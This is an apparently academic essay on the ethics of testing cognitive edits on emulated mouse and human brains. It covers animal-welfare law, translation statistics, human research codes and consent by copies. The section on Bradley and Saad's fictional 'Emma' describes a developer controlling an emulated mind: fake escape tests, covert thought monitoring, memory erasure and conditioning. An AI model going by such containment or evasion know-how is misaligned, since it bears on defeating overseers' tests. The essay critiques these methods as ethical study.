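Animal researchers in many countries follow the "3Rs", which the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *The Principles of the 3Rs*, replacement means using suitable methods without animals, reduction means using as few animals as the science allows, and refinement means changing procedures and care to improve welfare and minimise suffering.

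The laboratory's page lists computer modelling as a form of replacement, alongside cells in culture and human volunteers. That makes sense for ordinary computer models, which nobody suspects of feeling anything. If Sandberg is right, however, an emulated mouse may have feelings, so reduction and refinement still apply to it, even though the list would treat switching to one as enough to meet a scientist's ethical obligations.

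Emulation helps most with refinement, which means reducing the suffering of test animals. Staff could read the activity of every neuron without surgery and examine the brain without killing the animal. They could stop a run within a fraction of a second of a warning sign. They might also block pain, but then they could miss some harms. For example, an edit that slows the breakdown of dopamine could make an animal oversensitive to pain, and staff would not see this in an emulation that feels no pain.

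Emulation also creates its own welfare problems. Ars Technica reports that Sandberg's concerns include a blindingly monotonous environment. European rules require laboratories to house social species such as mice in groups, and a faithful emulated mouse would presumably miss the company of other mice, along with any smells and nesting material the programmer had left out. Running the emulation faster would make this worse, because at a hundred times normal speed, a mouse left alone for a ten-hour night would experience nearly six weeks of isolation.

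Reduction is more complicated, because copies improve the statistics in only one way. When scientists compare two groups of living mice, they need enough animals to average out the differences between individuals. A common rule of thumb is 16σ²/δ² animals per group, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If σ and δ are equal, each group needs 16 mice, for a total of 32. With an emulation, researchers can start an edited and an unedited copy from the same saved state, in the same surroundings and with the same random numbers, and attribute any difference between them to the edit.

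But that difference is the edit's effect on one particular mouse. Suppose the effect varies between mice with variance σ_b², and between runs of the same mouse, given different chance events, with variance σ_w². If the laboratory scans *m* mice and runs *k* pairs of copies from each, the variance of its estimate of the average effect is

σ_b²/*m* + σ_w²/(*mk*).

Running more copies shrinks only the second term. Suppose, as an invented example, that both standard deviations are 10 points on a memory test. A thousand pairs from one mouse would then give a standard error of 10 points, while ten pairs from each of ten mice, a tenth as many copies, would give 3.3 points. The laboratory can therefore use fewer copies only by killing more originals, and a committee that counted only the copies or only the originals would be misled.

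If an emulation's starting state and inputs fully determine a run, repeating it yields no new information, and a recording would serve just as well. Bostrom argued in 2006 that running the same brain twice produces two sets of experiences, even if they are identical. If he is right, needless repeats add suffering for no benefit, and laboratories should share recordings rather than saved states where they can.

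A rollback returns a copy to an earlier saved state, erasing any fear or injury left by a trial. Living animals cannot be rolled back, which is partly why European law restricts their reuse after a painful procedure. A mouse rolled back to its state before a trial would carry no accumulated harm for the reuse rule to limit. But if the mouse can feel pain, it still felt pain during the trial. A laboratory that counted only lasting effects could put one mouse through a thousand painful trials, roll it back each time and record no harm.

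The cost of buying, housing and feeding mice limits how many an ordinary laboratory uses, whatever the committee thinks. Cost would also limit the number of emulated mice at first, although people often assume that an extra copy would cost almost nothing. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts the cost of running a human emulation at 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons to a human's 86 billion, so if cost is proportional to neurons, an emulated mouse would cost about 16 to 65 dollars an hour. Running one for a week would cost more than most living laboratory mice. The limit would weaken as computing became cheaper, and it would not restrain a company that already owned idle machines.

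### Harm-benefit review and severity classes

European Union Directive 2010/63 is among the strictest laws on animal research. It covers living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but not software. A committee reviewing experiments on emulated animals could still borrow its procedure. Before a project starts, a public authority checks it against the 3Rs and weighs the expected harm to the animals against the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment. The authority also classifies each procedure as mild, moderate, severe or non-recovery, which means that the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes. With narrow exceptions, the directive forbids procedures that cause severe pain or distress that is likely to last and that nobody can relieve.

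Genetic alteration is probably the directive's closest equivalent to an edit. The directive's examples of severe procedures include breeding animals with a disorder, such as Huntington's disease, that is likely to impair them severely and persistently. An edit that might cause repeated seizures would belong in the same class. But breeders of Huntington's mice know roughly what to expect, whereas a laboratory tests an edit because it cannot predict the effects. The cautious approach would be to classify each new edit by the worst effect that earlier tests have not ruled out, and to reclassify it as results come in.

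A severity class describes what one animal is likely to go through, so a moderate procedure is classed as moderate whether it uses ten mice or ten million. The directive leaves the number of animals to the harm-benefit review. Nobody proposes using ten million living mice, but somebody might propose using ten million copies. The review would therefore need a limit on total harm, perhaps a number of subjective hours in each class, as well as an estimate of how many animals the project will use.

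The directive permits research aimed at modifying physiological conditions in human beings, so a project on human memory might qualify if it used mice. But applied research may use monkeys only in connection with debilitating or life-threatening human conditions, and the use of great apes is almost completely prohibited. If the same rules applied to emulations, a laboratory could not use emulated monkeys to develop enhancements for healthy people unless it presented the work as basic research. The rules would therefore exclude the most useful subjects, since monkey and ape brains would reveal the most about human ones.

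Committees also have to predict benefits, and the evidence on such predictions is discouraging. *Animal to human translation*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which Lindl and colleagues followed 51 applications to experiment on animals and found that very little had reached patients within ten years. Ten years may be too short for a new treatment, but a committee would still have reason to discount an enhancement laboratory's predictions for its emulated mice. Sandberg's first question in *Can software suffer?* (2014) is whether the emulation is accurate enough to be a worthwhile scientific tool. A committee would need to know this too, because a mouse model too crude to predict anything has no benefit to justify even a mild harm.

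Chomanski doubts that review of this kind would work well. He cites research that finds no workable criteria for judging how well ethics boards protect their subjects, and scholars who think the Animal Welfare Act is underenforced. He suggests that emulated people could earn money to pay for protection but emulated animals could not, so he would let outsiders sue on the animals' behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that plaintiffs would then profit from abuse, and hopes that laboratories' liability insurers would limit the problem. Lawsuits would also rely on logs that the laboratory controls as evidence. Review before an experiment at least makes the laboratory describe its plans while it still needs permission.

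### How often animal findings carry over to people

Nobody has tried an edit on an emulated animal, let alone tested the same edit in people. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where scientists have begun to tally what happens to treatments after animal tests.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, gathered 122 systematic reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. They looked for each therapy's first animal study, first human study, first randomised trial (in which chance decides who receives the treatment) and any official approval. Of the 281 therapies whose first animal study was at least ten years old, half had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval.

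The 5% approval rate depends heavily on one field. Diseases of the circulation, including stroke and cardiac arrest, account for 166 of the 281 therapies, and only 1% of those won approval. Leaving them out raises the rate to about 10%. None of the 16 therapies for mental disorders, which are closer to the memory laboratory's concerns, won approval, though with so few the true rate could be almost 20%. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that their sources were reviews of translation, which scientists may be more likely to write in fields where something has already worked, and this could make the figures too high.

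They also report 86% "concordance" between animal and human results, but this figure does not measure whether the same therapies worked in both. For 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each, they divided the share of positive results in one kind of study by the share in the other, and pooled the ratios. Overall, 79% of the animal studies were positive, against 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials. If one drug worked only in mice and another only in people, the two shares would be equal and the ratio would be 1, even though the animal and human results disagreed for both drugs.

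*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, September 2026), a narrower study, reaches a similar figure by a different method. It examined 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 that treated acute injuries, such as spinal cord damage, in rats, mice and other small animals. A fifth of the studies led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs with enough human data to judge, regulators had approved three (3.6%) as new drugs for the use tested in animals. This strict standard leaves out 29 drugs approved for some other use and four that count as successes with caveats. But the 83 had already reached human trials, so the rate for everything tried in rodents must be lower.

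The three successes also had safety problems. One is growth hormone, which researchers had tested on burned animals. In a trial of 532 intensive-care patients, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of the others. Entwistle and colleagues count this among the harms that the animal studies failed to predict. Unpredicted harms matter more than a lack of benefit when the treatment is an enhancement, because a healthy person could do without it.

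Approval is an imperfect measure of whether animals predict human responses. In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026) read 86 works that cite Ineichen and colleagues and sorted them by their attitude to animal research. He favours methods without animals and did the sorting alone, but he is careful about the 5% approval rate. A therapy can miss approval for reasons unrelated to the animal results, such as a lack of money or unreliable manufacturing. However, he treats the 5% as a share of therapies that succeeded in animals. Ineichen and colleagues counted therapies tested in animals, including some that failed there, so the approval rate among successes is probably somewhat higher.

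### Which causes of failure an emulation would remove

Many animal experiments are badly controlled. Entwistle and colleagues judged the method of randomisation adequate in only 18% of the studies they reviewed, and they could be confident in only 34% that the people scoring the results did not know which animals had received the treatment. Emulation would make both faults easy to avoid. The unedited copy is an almost perfect control, and a program can assign the edits and score the tests without anyone knowing which copy is which. Small samples would also be less of a problem, though the number of scanned originals would still set a limit.

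Some differences between treating mice and treating patients would disappear as well. In studies of cardiac arrest, Ineichen and colleagues note, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, and patients after about 19.4. An edit takes effect when the programmer chooses. Rodents and people also absorb and break down drugs differently, but an edit has no dose to absorb. Animal studies missed a severe side effect of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, because it came from a virus that rodents do not carry. An emulated brain has no such virus. In these respects an edit should carry over from mouse to human better than a drug does.

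How much emulation would improve animal testing depends on how far the present failures are due to bad methods. Sueur thinks bad methods explain only some of them. He observes that measured benefits shrink when scientists make animal studies more rigorous, and infers that a real gap between the species remains. The inference is weak. If careless methods exaggerate benefits, careful ones should show smaller benefits whether the gap is large or small. Some worthless treatments would then fail in animals rather than later in patients.

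The reasons to expect a gap are stronger for memory edits. The programmer has to decide which connections in the mouse correspond to the human ones the edit would change. A mouse's prefrontal cortex is tiny and differently organised, and neuroscientists dispute which of its areas match the human areas that support working memory. An edit that is safe in the mouse may therefore alter a different circuit in a person, or one that has additional functions. Errors in the two emulations add to the uncertainty, since a mistake in the mouse model could make a harmful edit look safe even if mouse and human brains were alike.

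Animal trials cannot detect some harms, including the changes to values and self-understanding that most concern people who want safer emulations. A mouse can do a simple version of delayed matching, such as remembering which arm of a maze it visited last. It can also show aggression, fear, seizures, loss of interest in food and withdrawal from other mice. But a mouse has no account of its own life for an edit to disturb, and researchers cannot use it to learn whether the edit would make a human emulation less honest, weaken its attachment to its principles or leave it unable to follow a long argument.

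Choosing an animal closer to humans would reduce the differences in anatomy and, to some extent, in social behaviour, but the moral objections would be stronger. Even tests on such an animal would do little to reveal harms that only a language user can report.

### What a pass in the animal screen is worth

A calculation shows how these failures add up. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that 5% of candidate edits are safe in humans, which fits the expectation of the researcher Carl Shulman, quoted by Sloat, that most experimental alterations would leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Suppose also that the animal trial passes 80% of the safe edits and 30% of the unsafe ones. Of 1,000 edits, 50 are safe and 40 of those pass, while 950 are unsafe and 285 of those pass. The probability that an edit which has passed is safe is

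40 / (40 + 285) ≈ 12%.

About seven in eight of the edits that pass would therefore still harm a person, even though the screen catches most of the unsafe ones, because there are so many more unsafe edits to begin with. A candidate's odds of being safe start at 1 to 19, and passing the screen multiplies them by 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7. For a passing edit to have an even chance of being safe, the screen would have to multiply the odds by 19, which means letting through only about 4% of unsafe edits while still passing 80% of safe ones.

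Earlier screening on partial models would help by raising the share of safe edits among the candidates. If it had raised that share from 5% to 20%, an edit that passed in animals would have a 40% chance of being safe.

Even with the worse odds, the screen would prevent about 27 damaged human variants. Without it, the laboratory would try all 40 edits on emulated people, and about 38 would do damage. With it, about 13 edits would go forward, and about 11 of those would do damage. The screen would also reject at least one of the two safe edits about 36% of the time. If the trials used 20 mouse variants for each edit, two from each of ten originals, the laboratory would create 800 mouse variants, or about 30 for each damaged human variant prevented. Technicians would also have killed the ten original mice for the scans. A committee that accepts present animal research would probably approve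 that ratio for mild or moderate procedures, but it might not if most of the 800 had severe seizures.

Testing on a second species would raise the chance that a passing edit is safe from 12% to 27% if the two screens' errors were independent, but they probably would not be. An edit that damages a person's judgment about promises will pass tests on rats for the same reason that it passed tests on mice. If all the unsafe edits that passed the first screen were like that, the chance would still be 12% after the second.

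The 30% would also be wrong for some kinds of edit. Suppose the laboratory moves from memory edits to edits meant to make an emulated person more trustworthy. The mouse trial could still catch gross damage such as seizures, but most unsafe edits of this kind would harm something that a mouse lacks. If the trial passed 70% of the unsafe edits and 80% of the safe ones, an edit that passed would have just under a 6% chance of being safe, compared with 5% before testing.

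## What the codes of human research ethics would require

In the worked example, most of the edits that passed in emulated mice would still harm a person, so trials on emulated people would endanger their subjects. Doctors and governments have written rules for dangerous experiments on people since the 1940s. The Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report have shaped most of these rules. All three were written with living volunteers in mind, who have a life outside the study.

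### Three codes and the abuses behind them

The Nuremberg Code came out of the trial of 23 German physicians and administrators, some of whom had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Several defendants argued that no law or informal statement separated legal experiments from illegal ones, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nuremberg Code*. Leo Alexander, an American doctor who worked with the prosecution, responded with a memorandum of six conditions for legitimate research. The judges included almost all of them in their August 1947 verdict and expanded the list to ten. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", and most of the others limit risk and suffering.

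The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 to protect people from unethical medical experiments. The WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* lists later additions, including independent review committees in 1975. The current text, *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), applies to healthy volunteers as well as patients and places each participant's rights and interests above the pursuit of knowledge.

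The Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors observed poor black men with syphilis and withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 published the report in 1979. HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* reproduces the text, which names three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain consent and to protect people who cannot decide for themselves. Beneficence requires them to limit harm and seek benefit. Justice requires a fair division of the burdens and benefits of research.

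### Applying the requirements to a copy

Voluntary consent requires information, understanding and freedom from pressure. The person being scanned could have all of these before the scan, but it is much less clear how a copy could consent to a trial that starts as soon as the copy exists. Researchers must explain a study's aims, methods, risks and funding. A copy would also need to know that it is a copy, how fast it is running and what will happen to it at the end. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold some facts if the study truly depends on it, the hidden risks are no more than minimal and participants are told everything afterwards where appropriate. Even then, researchers must answer direct questions truthfully, so they would have to tell a copy that it was an emulation if it asked.

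The Nuremberg Code's requirement for prior animal work applies to emulated minds without change. Researchers must base an experiment on animal results and on knowledge of the problem, so that the expected results justify it. A laboratory could run the mouse trials and still fail to meet this requirement, because success in mice is such weak evidence that an edit is safe in people. A committee should therefore ask how much the animal results raised the odds that the edit is safe. The Code also rules out experiments that are "random and unnecessary in nature", which would be a strong objection to trying all 19,900 pairs of edits on people in case some of them work.

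The rule against unnecessary suffering also applies unchanged but, like Europe's severity classes for animal procedures, it doesn't limit the number of subjects. A designer who needed a thousand distressed variants for a precise answer could call all their distress necessary. In ordinary research, the difficulty of finding volunteers limits how many people suffer. Under the Belmont Report, however, brutal or inhumane treatment is never justified.

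The Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that researchers have prior reason to believe will kill or disable subjects, except perhaps when the experimenters are also subjects. If most of the edits that passed in mice would do lasting damage to a person's mind, this rule alone would stop the trials. The laboratory might reply that a rollback would undo any injury, but a rollback would also erase the copy's life since the saved state. The rule would therefore need restating to settle whether a rollback counts as a cure or as something closer to a death, and whether deleting a copy counts as killing it.

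The rules on withdrawal would need more rewriting. The Nuremberg Code lets subjects end an experiment when continuing seems impossible to them, and the Declaration of Helsinki lets them withdraw at any time without reprisal. A living volunteer can usually walk out, but a copy can only ask to stop, and an edit might damage the judgment it needs to ask. If the copy ran at a hundred times normal speed and the staff took an hour to answer, it would wait more than four days by its own clock. The copy would also have no home to go to. If the staff stopped the run, the copy would experience nothing further, and if they left it running in the same surroundings, it might not feel that it had left. A right to withdraw would therefore have to include a place to go, such as a simulated home where nobody runs further trials.

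The codes also require risk to be in proportion to benefit. Under the Nuremberg Code, the risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. The Declaration of Helsinki defines the main purpose of medical research in terms of disease and health, and its principles hold even in public health emergencies. A laboratory trying to enhance healthy people would therefore struggle to justify a serious risk to its subjects. The Belmont Report is more permissive. It gives special weight to the subject's own risks and benefits, but allows that other people's interests may sometimes be enough to justify a risk if the subject's rights are protected.

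Fair selection of subjects has no clear meaning for copies of an emulated mind. The Belmont Report warns against choosing groups because they are easily available or easy to manipulate, and copies are both. But the edits can only be tested on emulations, so researchers could not turn to a less burdened group. They could choose fairly among copies from the same saved state by drawing lots. It is harder to decide how to count the burden, because a thousand copies of one volunteer could be a thousand people who have each borne one trial or, in some sense, one person who has borne a thousand.

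Under the Declaration of Helsinki, research on particularly vulnerable groups must respond to their needs, and they must stand to benefit from it. People who cannot consent may take part only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden. A healthy copy would have an adult's understanding, but its position would resemble a prisoner's, since the laboratory would control its surroundings, its speed and whether it ran at all. The Belmont Report presents research on prisoners as a dilemma, because excluding them denies them a choice and including them may exploit their confinement. If a trial caused a variant to lose the ability to consent, the stricter rule for people who cannot consent would apply, and a trial that was permissible when it began could become impermissible.

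Independent review would also work well for emulated minds if committees scheduled it by subjective time. If a committee met monthly, a copy running at a hundred times normal speed would go about eight subjective years between reviews. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes approving trials in stages, starting with a small part of a mind for a brief time, much as drug trials start with small doses. The proposal is based on the assumption that emotions cannot amount to suffering until engineers connect them to a sense of self. That is doubtful, because newborn babies may have no developed idea of themselves, yet few people now think they cannot suffer.

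The Declaration of Helsinki also requires sponsors to compensate and treat people whom the research harms, and to arrange continued access to treatments that worked. A copy would need a computer just to stay alive. Running one human emulation for a year at normal speed would cost an estimated 175 to 700 million dollars, and running the 13 variants in the worked example would cost 2.3 to 9.1 billion dollars a year. Care after the trial would have to include this upkeep, and a laboratory that could not afford it should not start the copies.

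### Whether the law would recognise the subject

American law would probably not count an emulation as a research subject. The main federal regulation on research with people, the Common Rule, defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom an investigator conducts research, according to the text published by the Social Security Administration. No court appears to have considered whether software could be such an individual, and a judge would have to interpret "living" very broadly to include it. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) also indicates that the rule applies only to research that federal departments conduct, support or regulate. It might therefore not cover a company that spent its own money and needed no federal approval.

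According to Stanford's *Human Subject* (2021), the Common Rule's definition of a human subject covers living people with whom researchers interact or whose identifiable private information they use. The original would qualify as a volunteer while the staff recorded their brain activity. Once the scan killed the volunteer, the Common Rule would protect nobody, though other laws on bodies and personal data might still apply.

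The Declaration of Helsinki covers research on identifiable human data and does not limit this to data about living people. An emulation would therefore count at least as information about the person it was copied from. Researchers would need consent to store and reuse it, and a committee would have to oversee that use. These provisions would protect that person's privacy and wishes, but they would not help an emulation in distress.

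The declaration is a statement by a professional body and is not itself law. The Nuremberg Code is no easier to enforce, since its legal force was never well established. According to a document from Washington Courts, none of the specific findings against the Nuremberg defendants mentioned the code.

IEET predicts that regulators will dismiss early emulations as "just code", so the first ones will have little or no formal protection. It expects agencies to demand ethically conducted trials later, before companies can sell emulations to the public. By then the riskiest trials would be over.

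### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a developer that works without such protection. Their story is about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match human values. After a series of AI disasters in the 2030s, governments ban any system more advanced than GPT-7, a fictional model. By 2080, scientists see emulation as the best route to general AI, and the ban does not cover it. The leading developer, a non-profit called OpenMind, has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys.

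OpenMind builds its first human emulation, Emma, from scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to averages. At first she hardly has a mind. After trial-and-error adjustments that take the computational equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she resembles someone dreaming or psychotic. After another million years or so of this, she becomes coherent.

OpenMind then begins safety testing by secretly placing her in virtual situations that set her interests against humanity's, often deceiving her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes an undesirable choice, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They erase it regularly even when she behaves well, so that she cannot form plans. They put her through betrayal, exclusion and bereavement to see whether her values hold, and attach fear and stress to unwanted thoughts until the thoughts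 stop. They also give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. They find she is most productive at office work when she believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday.

This stage takes about 10 million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. OpenMind then lets customers use Emma under supervision, while copies of her interact in virtual worlds without knowing that those worlds are closed. After about 10 billion more subjective years, OpenMind releases her without these limits, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

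Ten billion years is about 125 million human lifetimes of 80 years each. At the lower estimate of 20,000 dollars an hour, the computing would cost about 1.8 quintillion dollars, and the price would have to halve about thirty times to bring that below two billion dollars. The figures therefore depend on enormous progress in computing by 2080. Bradley and Saad offer the story as an illustration, and their argument requires only that developers could easily commit each wrong in it. They suggest that it is reasonable to assign a probability of at least 50% to Emma having moral interests, and unreasonable to assign a probability below 1% to her interests matching a human's. Even at 1%, the expected burden of the last stage would equal 100 million years of a human subject's life.

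### Ten wrongs and the codes

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways. The table lists each one with the closest provision in the three codes.

| Wrong | What OpenMind does | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes Emma for its own purposes while foreseeing the harm | None |
| Destruction | Deletes many versions of her | Nuremberg's rule on expected death |
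| Suffering | Uses fear, confusion and grief in training | Nuremberg's rule on unnecessary suffering |
| Deception | Hides where she is and what is happening to her | Belmont's limits on withholding facts |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs that conflict with its goals | Consent, and the general limits on harm |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts without her knowledge | Helsinki's rule on privacy |
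| Exploitation | Sells her labour without fair pay or free consent | Belmont's rule against undue influence |
| Confinement | Blocks her attempts to leave | The right to withdraw |
| Stunting | Holds back her abilities | Nuremberg's rule on disabling injury, at most |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no say in the arrangements that govern her | Helsinki's call to involve participants in research design |

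OpenMind would violate the codes many times, and a committee applying them could stop the project for lack of consent alone. The gaps in the codes matter more for a developer that tries to comply, because it could satisfy every provision and still do some of the things on the list.

The clearest gap in research codes concerns creation, because the codes assume that the subject exists independently of the study. OpenMind could argue that Emma's life is good on balance and that the only realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad reply that developers would be unlikely to pay for good lives, just as most shoppers do not pay more for meat from animals that lived well. They also deny that later pleasures erase a wrong, and quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of someone who punches a colleague after helping her to get a pay rise. A good life for a later version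 of Emma also would not benefit an earlier version that OpenMind had deleted.

The punch is an imperfect comparison, since the colleague would exist without it, whereas OpenMind claims that Emma could not exist without the testing. That defence works only if creating her requires the harms. Much of what OpenMind does, such as putting her back into the state that suits office work, makes her more profitable but is not needed to create her or even to make her safe.

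Under the codes, an injury is a loss relative to the subject's earlier condition, so stunting does not count as one. OpenMind raises Emma's abilities in small steps and reverses any gain that exceeds its limit, so she may never lose an ability that she had before the project began. Bradley and Saad add that choosing which of someone's capacities to enhance is a minor variation of the same wrong. This would also count against the memory laboratory if it chose the edits without giving the copies a say. But the claim seems too strong when an informed person asked for the edit.

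The Belmont conditions on deception apply to one study at a time, so they would allow deception to accumulate. A careful developer could design many small studies that each met the conditions, with minimal hidden risks and an honest explanation at the end. If the staff then returned the copy to its earlier state, it would forget both the study and the explanation. The staff could repeat this for years without the copy remembering any of it. A rule suited to copies would have to limit the total deception in a copy's life, including any it cannot remember.

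The Belmont Report's provision on exploitation mostly guards against payments so large that they tempt people into a study, and it does not guarantee Emma fair pay. Paying her would help, but Bradley and Saad doubt that any payment could be fair while she cannot look for other work or freely spend what she earns. Confinement raises a similar problem, because the report discusses prisoners held by someone other than the researchers, whereas Emma's researchers confine her themselves.

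Bradley and Saad add the challenge of showing that nobody has overlooked an eleventh wrong. Emma's mind differs from a human mind, so she might suffer in ways that no human can imagine. The Nuremberg Code requires researchers to disclose the hazards "reasonably to be expected", but they cannot disclose a harm they cannot conceive of. An emulation of one volunteer would raise this worry less than a composite like Emma, because its experiences should at first resemble the volunteer's. Each edit would make the volunteer's experiences a less reliable guide to the emulation's.

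## Consent by the person scanned and by the copy

Researchers could seek consent to a trial at three points. The original could agree before the scan. A copy could agree after waking, before anyone edits it. Or a copy could agree to branch, meaning that staff copy it again, edit one of the two copies and keep the other as a control. The laboratory with the memory edits would find it easiest to rely on the original's signature, because it could then start each variant with the edit already in place, without asking any copy. That would be defensible only if the original's consent also counts as the variant's.

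### Whether the copy is the person who agreed

*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, describes an imaginary patient, C, who has an untreatable illness and uploads himself by a method the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed. Surgeons would separate the two halves of C's brain, join each to an empty artificial half until his consciousness spread across both, and then connect the artificial halves to each other. The result would be a digital mind with C's memories, alongside what remained of C's own brain, and whether C would survive depends on what kind of thing he is.

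If C is a human organism, he dies of his illness and the digital mind is somebody else. A scanned volunteer would likewise die in the scan, and the copy would be a new person who remembers the volunteer's decision. On this view, by signing, the volunteer consents to another person being harmed.

If the volunteer is a mind, copying him produces several minds that share his past. They cannot all be him, because they would then be the same mind, yet one of them could die while the rest lived on. Some philosophers therefore hold that a mind continues only if it has a single successor. On this view, oddly, a copy started alone would inherit the volunteer's consent but lose it if a technician started a second copy in another room.

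The philosopher David Lewis avoided this oddity by counting people differently. On his account, if two people will exist after a split, two people existed before it and shared one life until then. Every copy would then have signed the form, but the number of people who signed would depend on how many copies the laboratory starts years later. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is psychological connection, which comes in degrees, rather than identity. The Uehiro writer favours a similar answer for C. Parfit also thought that a commitment might weaken as the connection does. If so, the decision to sign would have almost full force for a copy that woke this morning, and much less for one that had lived for twenty subjective years.

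Specialists have not settled whether a person can survive as an emulation. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that a person can, much as someone survives a coma by waking from it. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival. The respondents thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, but disagreed about whether it would revive anyone. A volunteer therefore cannot give informed consent on the understanding that she will wake up as the copy, because nobody knows whether she will.

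The dispute matters less to the laboratory than it seems. Volunteers in ordinary research may withdraw at any time, so even if Lewis is right and the copy did sign the form, the copy inherits at most an agreement that it is free to cancel. It cannot cancel it unless the staff wake it and ask whether it wants to continue.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask in *Uploading Brain into Computer* whether a contract binds an emulation that had no part in signing it. Sandberg asked Live Science whether a contract would apply to both parties after copying. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of a mind might share responsibilities, as a person's later self answers for what the earlier self did. That is plausible for debts. But courts in common-law countries generally will not force anyone to perform personal services, even under a valid contract, and the case for enforcing a promise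 to undergo an experiment is weaker still. Since such a promise would not bind the person who made it, it cannot bind the copy.

### What a remembered agreement is worth

A copy would remember signing the consent form whether or not it is the person who signed it. The memory therefore doesn't show that the copy agreed, although the laboratory might take it to.

Remembering an agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it one's own. If technicians inserted the volunteer's memory of signing into the emulation of a stranger, the stranger would also remember agreeing, but nobody would think that she had. If instead the volunteer signed the form, then hit her head on the way to the scanner and forgot signing it, her copy would remember nothing about the agreement, but on Lewis's view it would still have agreed.

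The copy remembers what the volunteer learned about the risks, why she accepted them and what doubts she had, so the staff can resume the discussion of consent where she left off. It also knows what it is like to be an emulation, which she could not know. Its answer is therefore better informed than hers, and the laboratory has a reason to ask for it even if the two are the same person.

A copy would also inherit the original's beliefs about identity. If a volunteer believes that the copy will be a different person, the copy will believe that someone else volunteered it. Her belief may be false, but she can predict this objection before the scan, and the laboratory should ask her how she would answer it.

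### The start-up problem

Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could justify what developers would do to an emulation. If a developer shapes an emulation until it agrees to its treatment, the shaping also needs consent, but it happens before anyone exists who could give it. They call this the start-up problem and illustrate it with a fictional emulation named Emma. Thousands of volunteers agreed to the scans used to create her, but none of them is Emma, and by the time she is coherent enough to consent, her developer has already shaped who she is.

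Bradley and Saad have other objections to relying on Emma's consent. She could not be properly informed, because safety testing requires deceiving her. Her consent would also need unusually strong evidence, since the treatment is harmful and mostly benefits others. They compare this to donating a kidney to a stranger, which requires stronger evidence of consent than a routine operation does. And because training keeps changing her, her agreement at one stage does not show that she would agree at the next.

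A faithful scan of an informed adult avoids most of these problems with consent. The volunteer developed her ability to say yes or no over forty years of ordinary life, and the laboratory only copied it. Her copy can understand a question as soon as it wakes, before anyone has altered it. Memory trials also need much less deception than tests of whether Emma would betray humanity, so researchers could tell the copy nearly everything relevant.

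The copy could not agree, as a copy, to being created. Chomanski makes this objection to emulations in general. An airline passenger chooses to put her life in the pilot's hands, but an emulation becomes dependent on its makers without having been able to accept or refuse. If the copy is the person who volunteered, it did accept that dependence, as the passenger did, and the objection fails. If the copy is somebody new, it could no more agree to its creation than a child can agree to be born. The laboratory would then need the justification a good parent has, that the life it is starting can be expected to go well. Waking an unedited copy into decent conditions might meet that standard, but waking a variant with a probably harmful edit already in place would not.

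The argument depends on the scan being faithful, and the first scans probably will not be. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the ethical issues of emulation. Several sets of parameters may fit the recordings from one brain equally well, so the staff will have to choose among candidate emulations, some of which may agree to things more readily than others. A laboratory that picked an agreeable candidate would have engineered its consent without editing it. To prevent this, the staff should fix the parameters before they ask any candidate about trials.

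Some emulations may be too damaged to consent, and Sandberg told Live Science that researchers would have a duty to care for them. IEET's proposal for ethical trials would let a review committee consent for an emulation that cannot, as parents do for a newborn, provided that the committee puts the emulation's interests first. That could justify trying to repair a damaged emulation but not testing a risky enhancement on a healthy one, because no committee could honestly say that a healthy copy's interests required it.

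### The branching trial

*Simulated Ethics and Brainmodding* (Patheos, 2012) is a blog post about testing a change that might improve people's moral instincts. The blogger thinks that testing it on simulated minds would amount to creating people for research and then destroying them. She would rather use a branching trial, in which volunteers who already live as software duplicate themselves and accept the change in one of the two copies. These volunteers would already know what life as software is like when they agreed to the trial.

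Agreeing to branch is still different from agreeing to an edit. Suppose the laboratory tests the 13 edits that passed the hypothetical mouse trials, about 11 of which would do damage, and keeps one unedited control for each edited copy. A copy deciding whether to branch might reason that about 11 of the 26 resulting copies will be harmed, and put its risk at about 42%. Once it wakes and learns that it is the one to be edited, its risk is about 85%. The earlier figure averaged the edited copy's risk with the control's, and the control's safety does not protect the edited copy.

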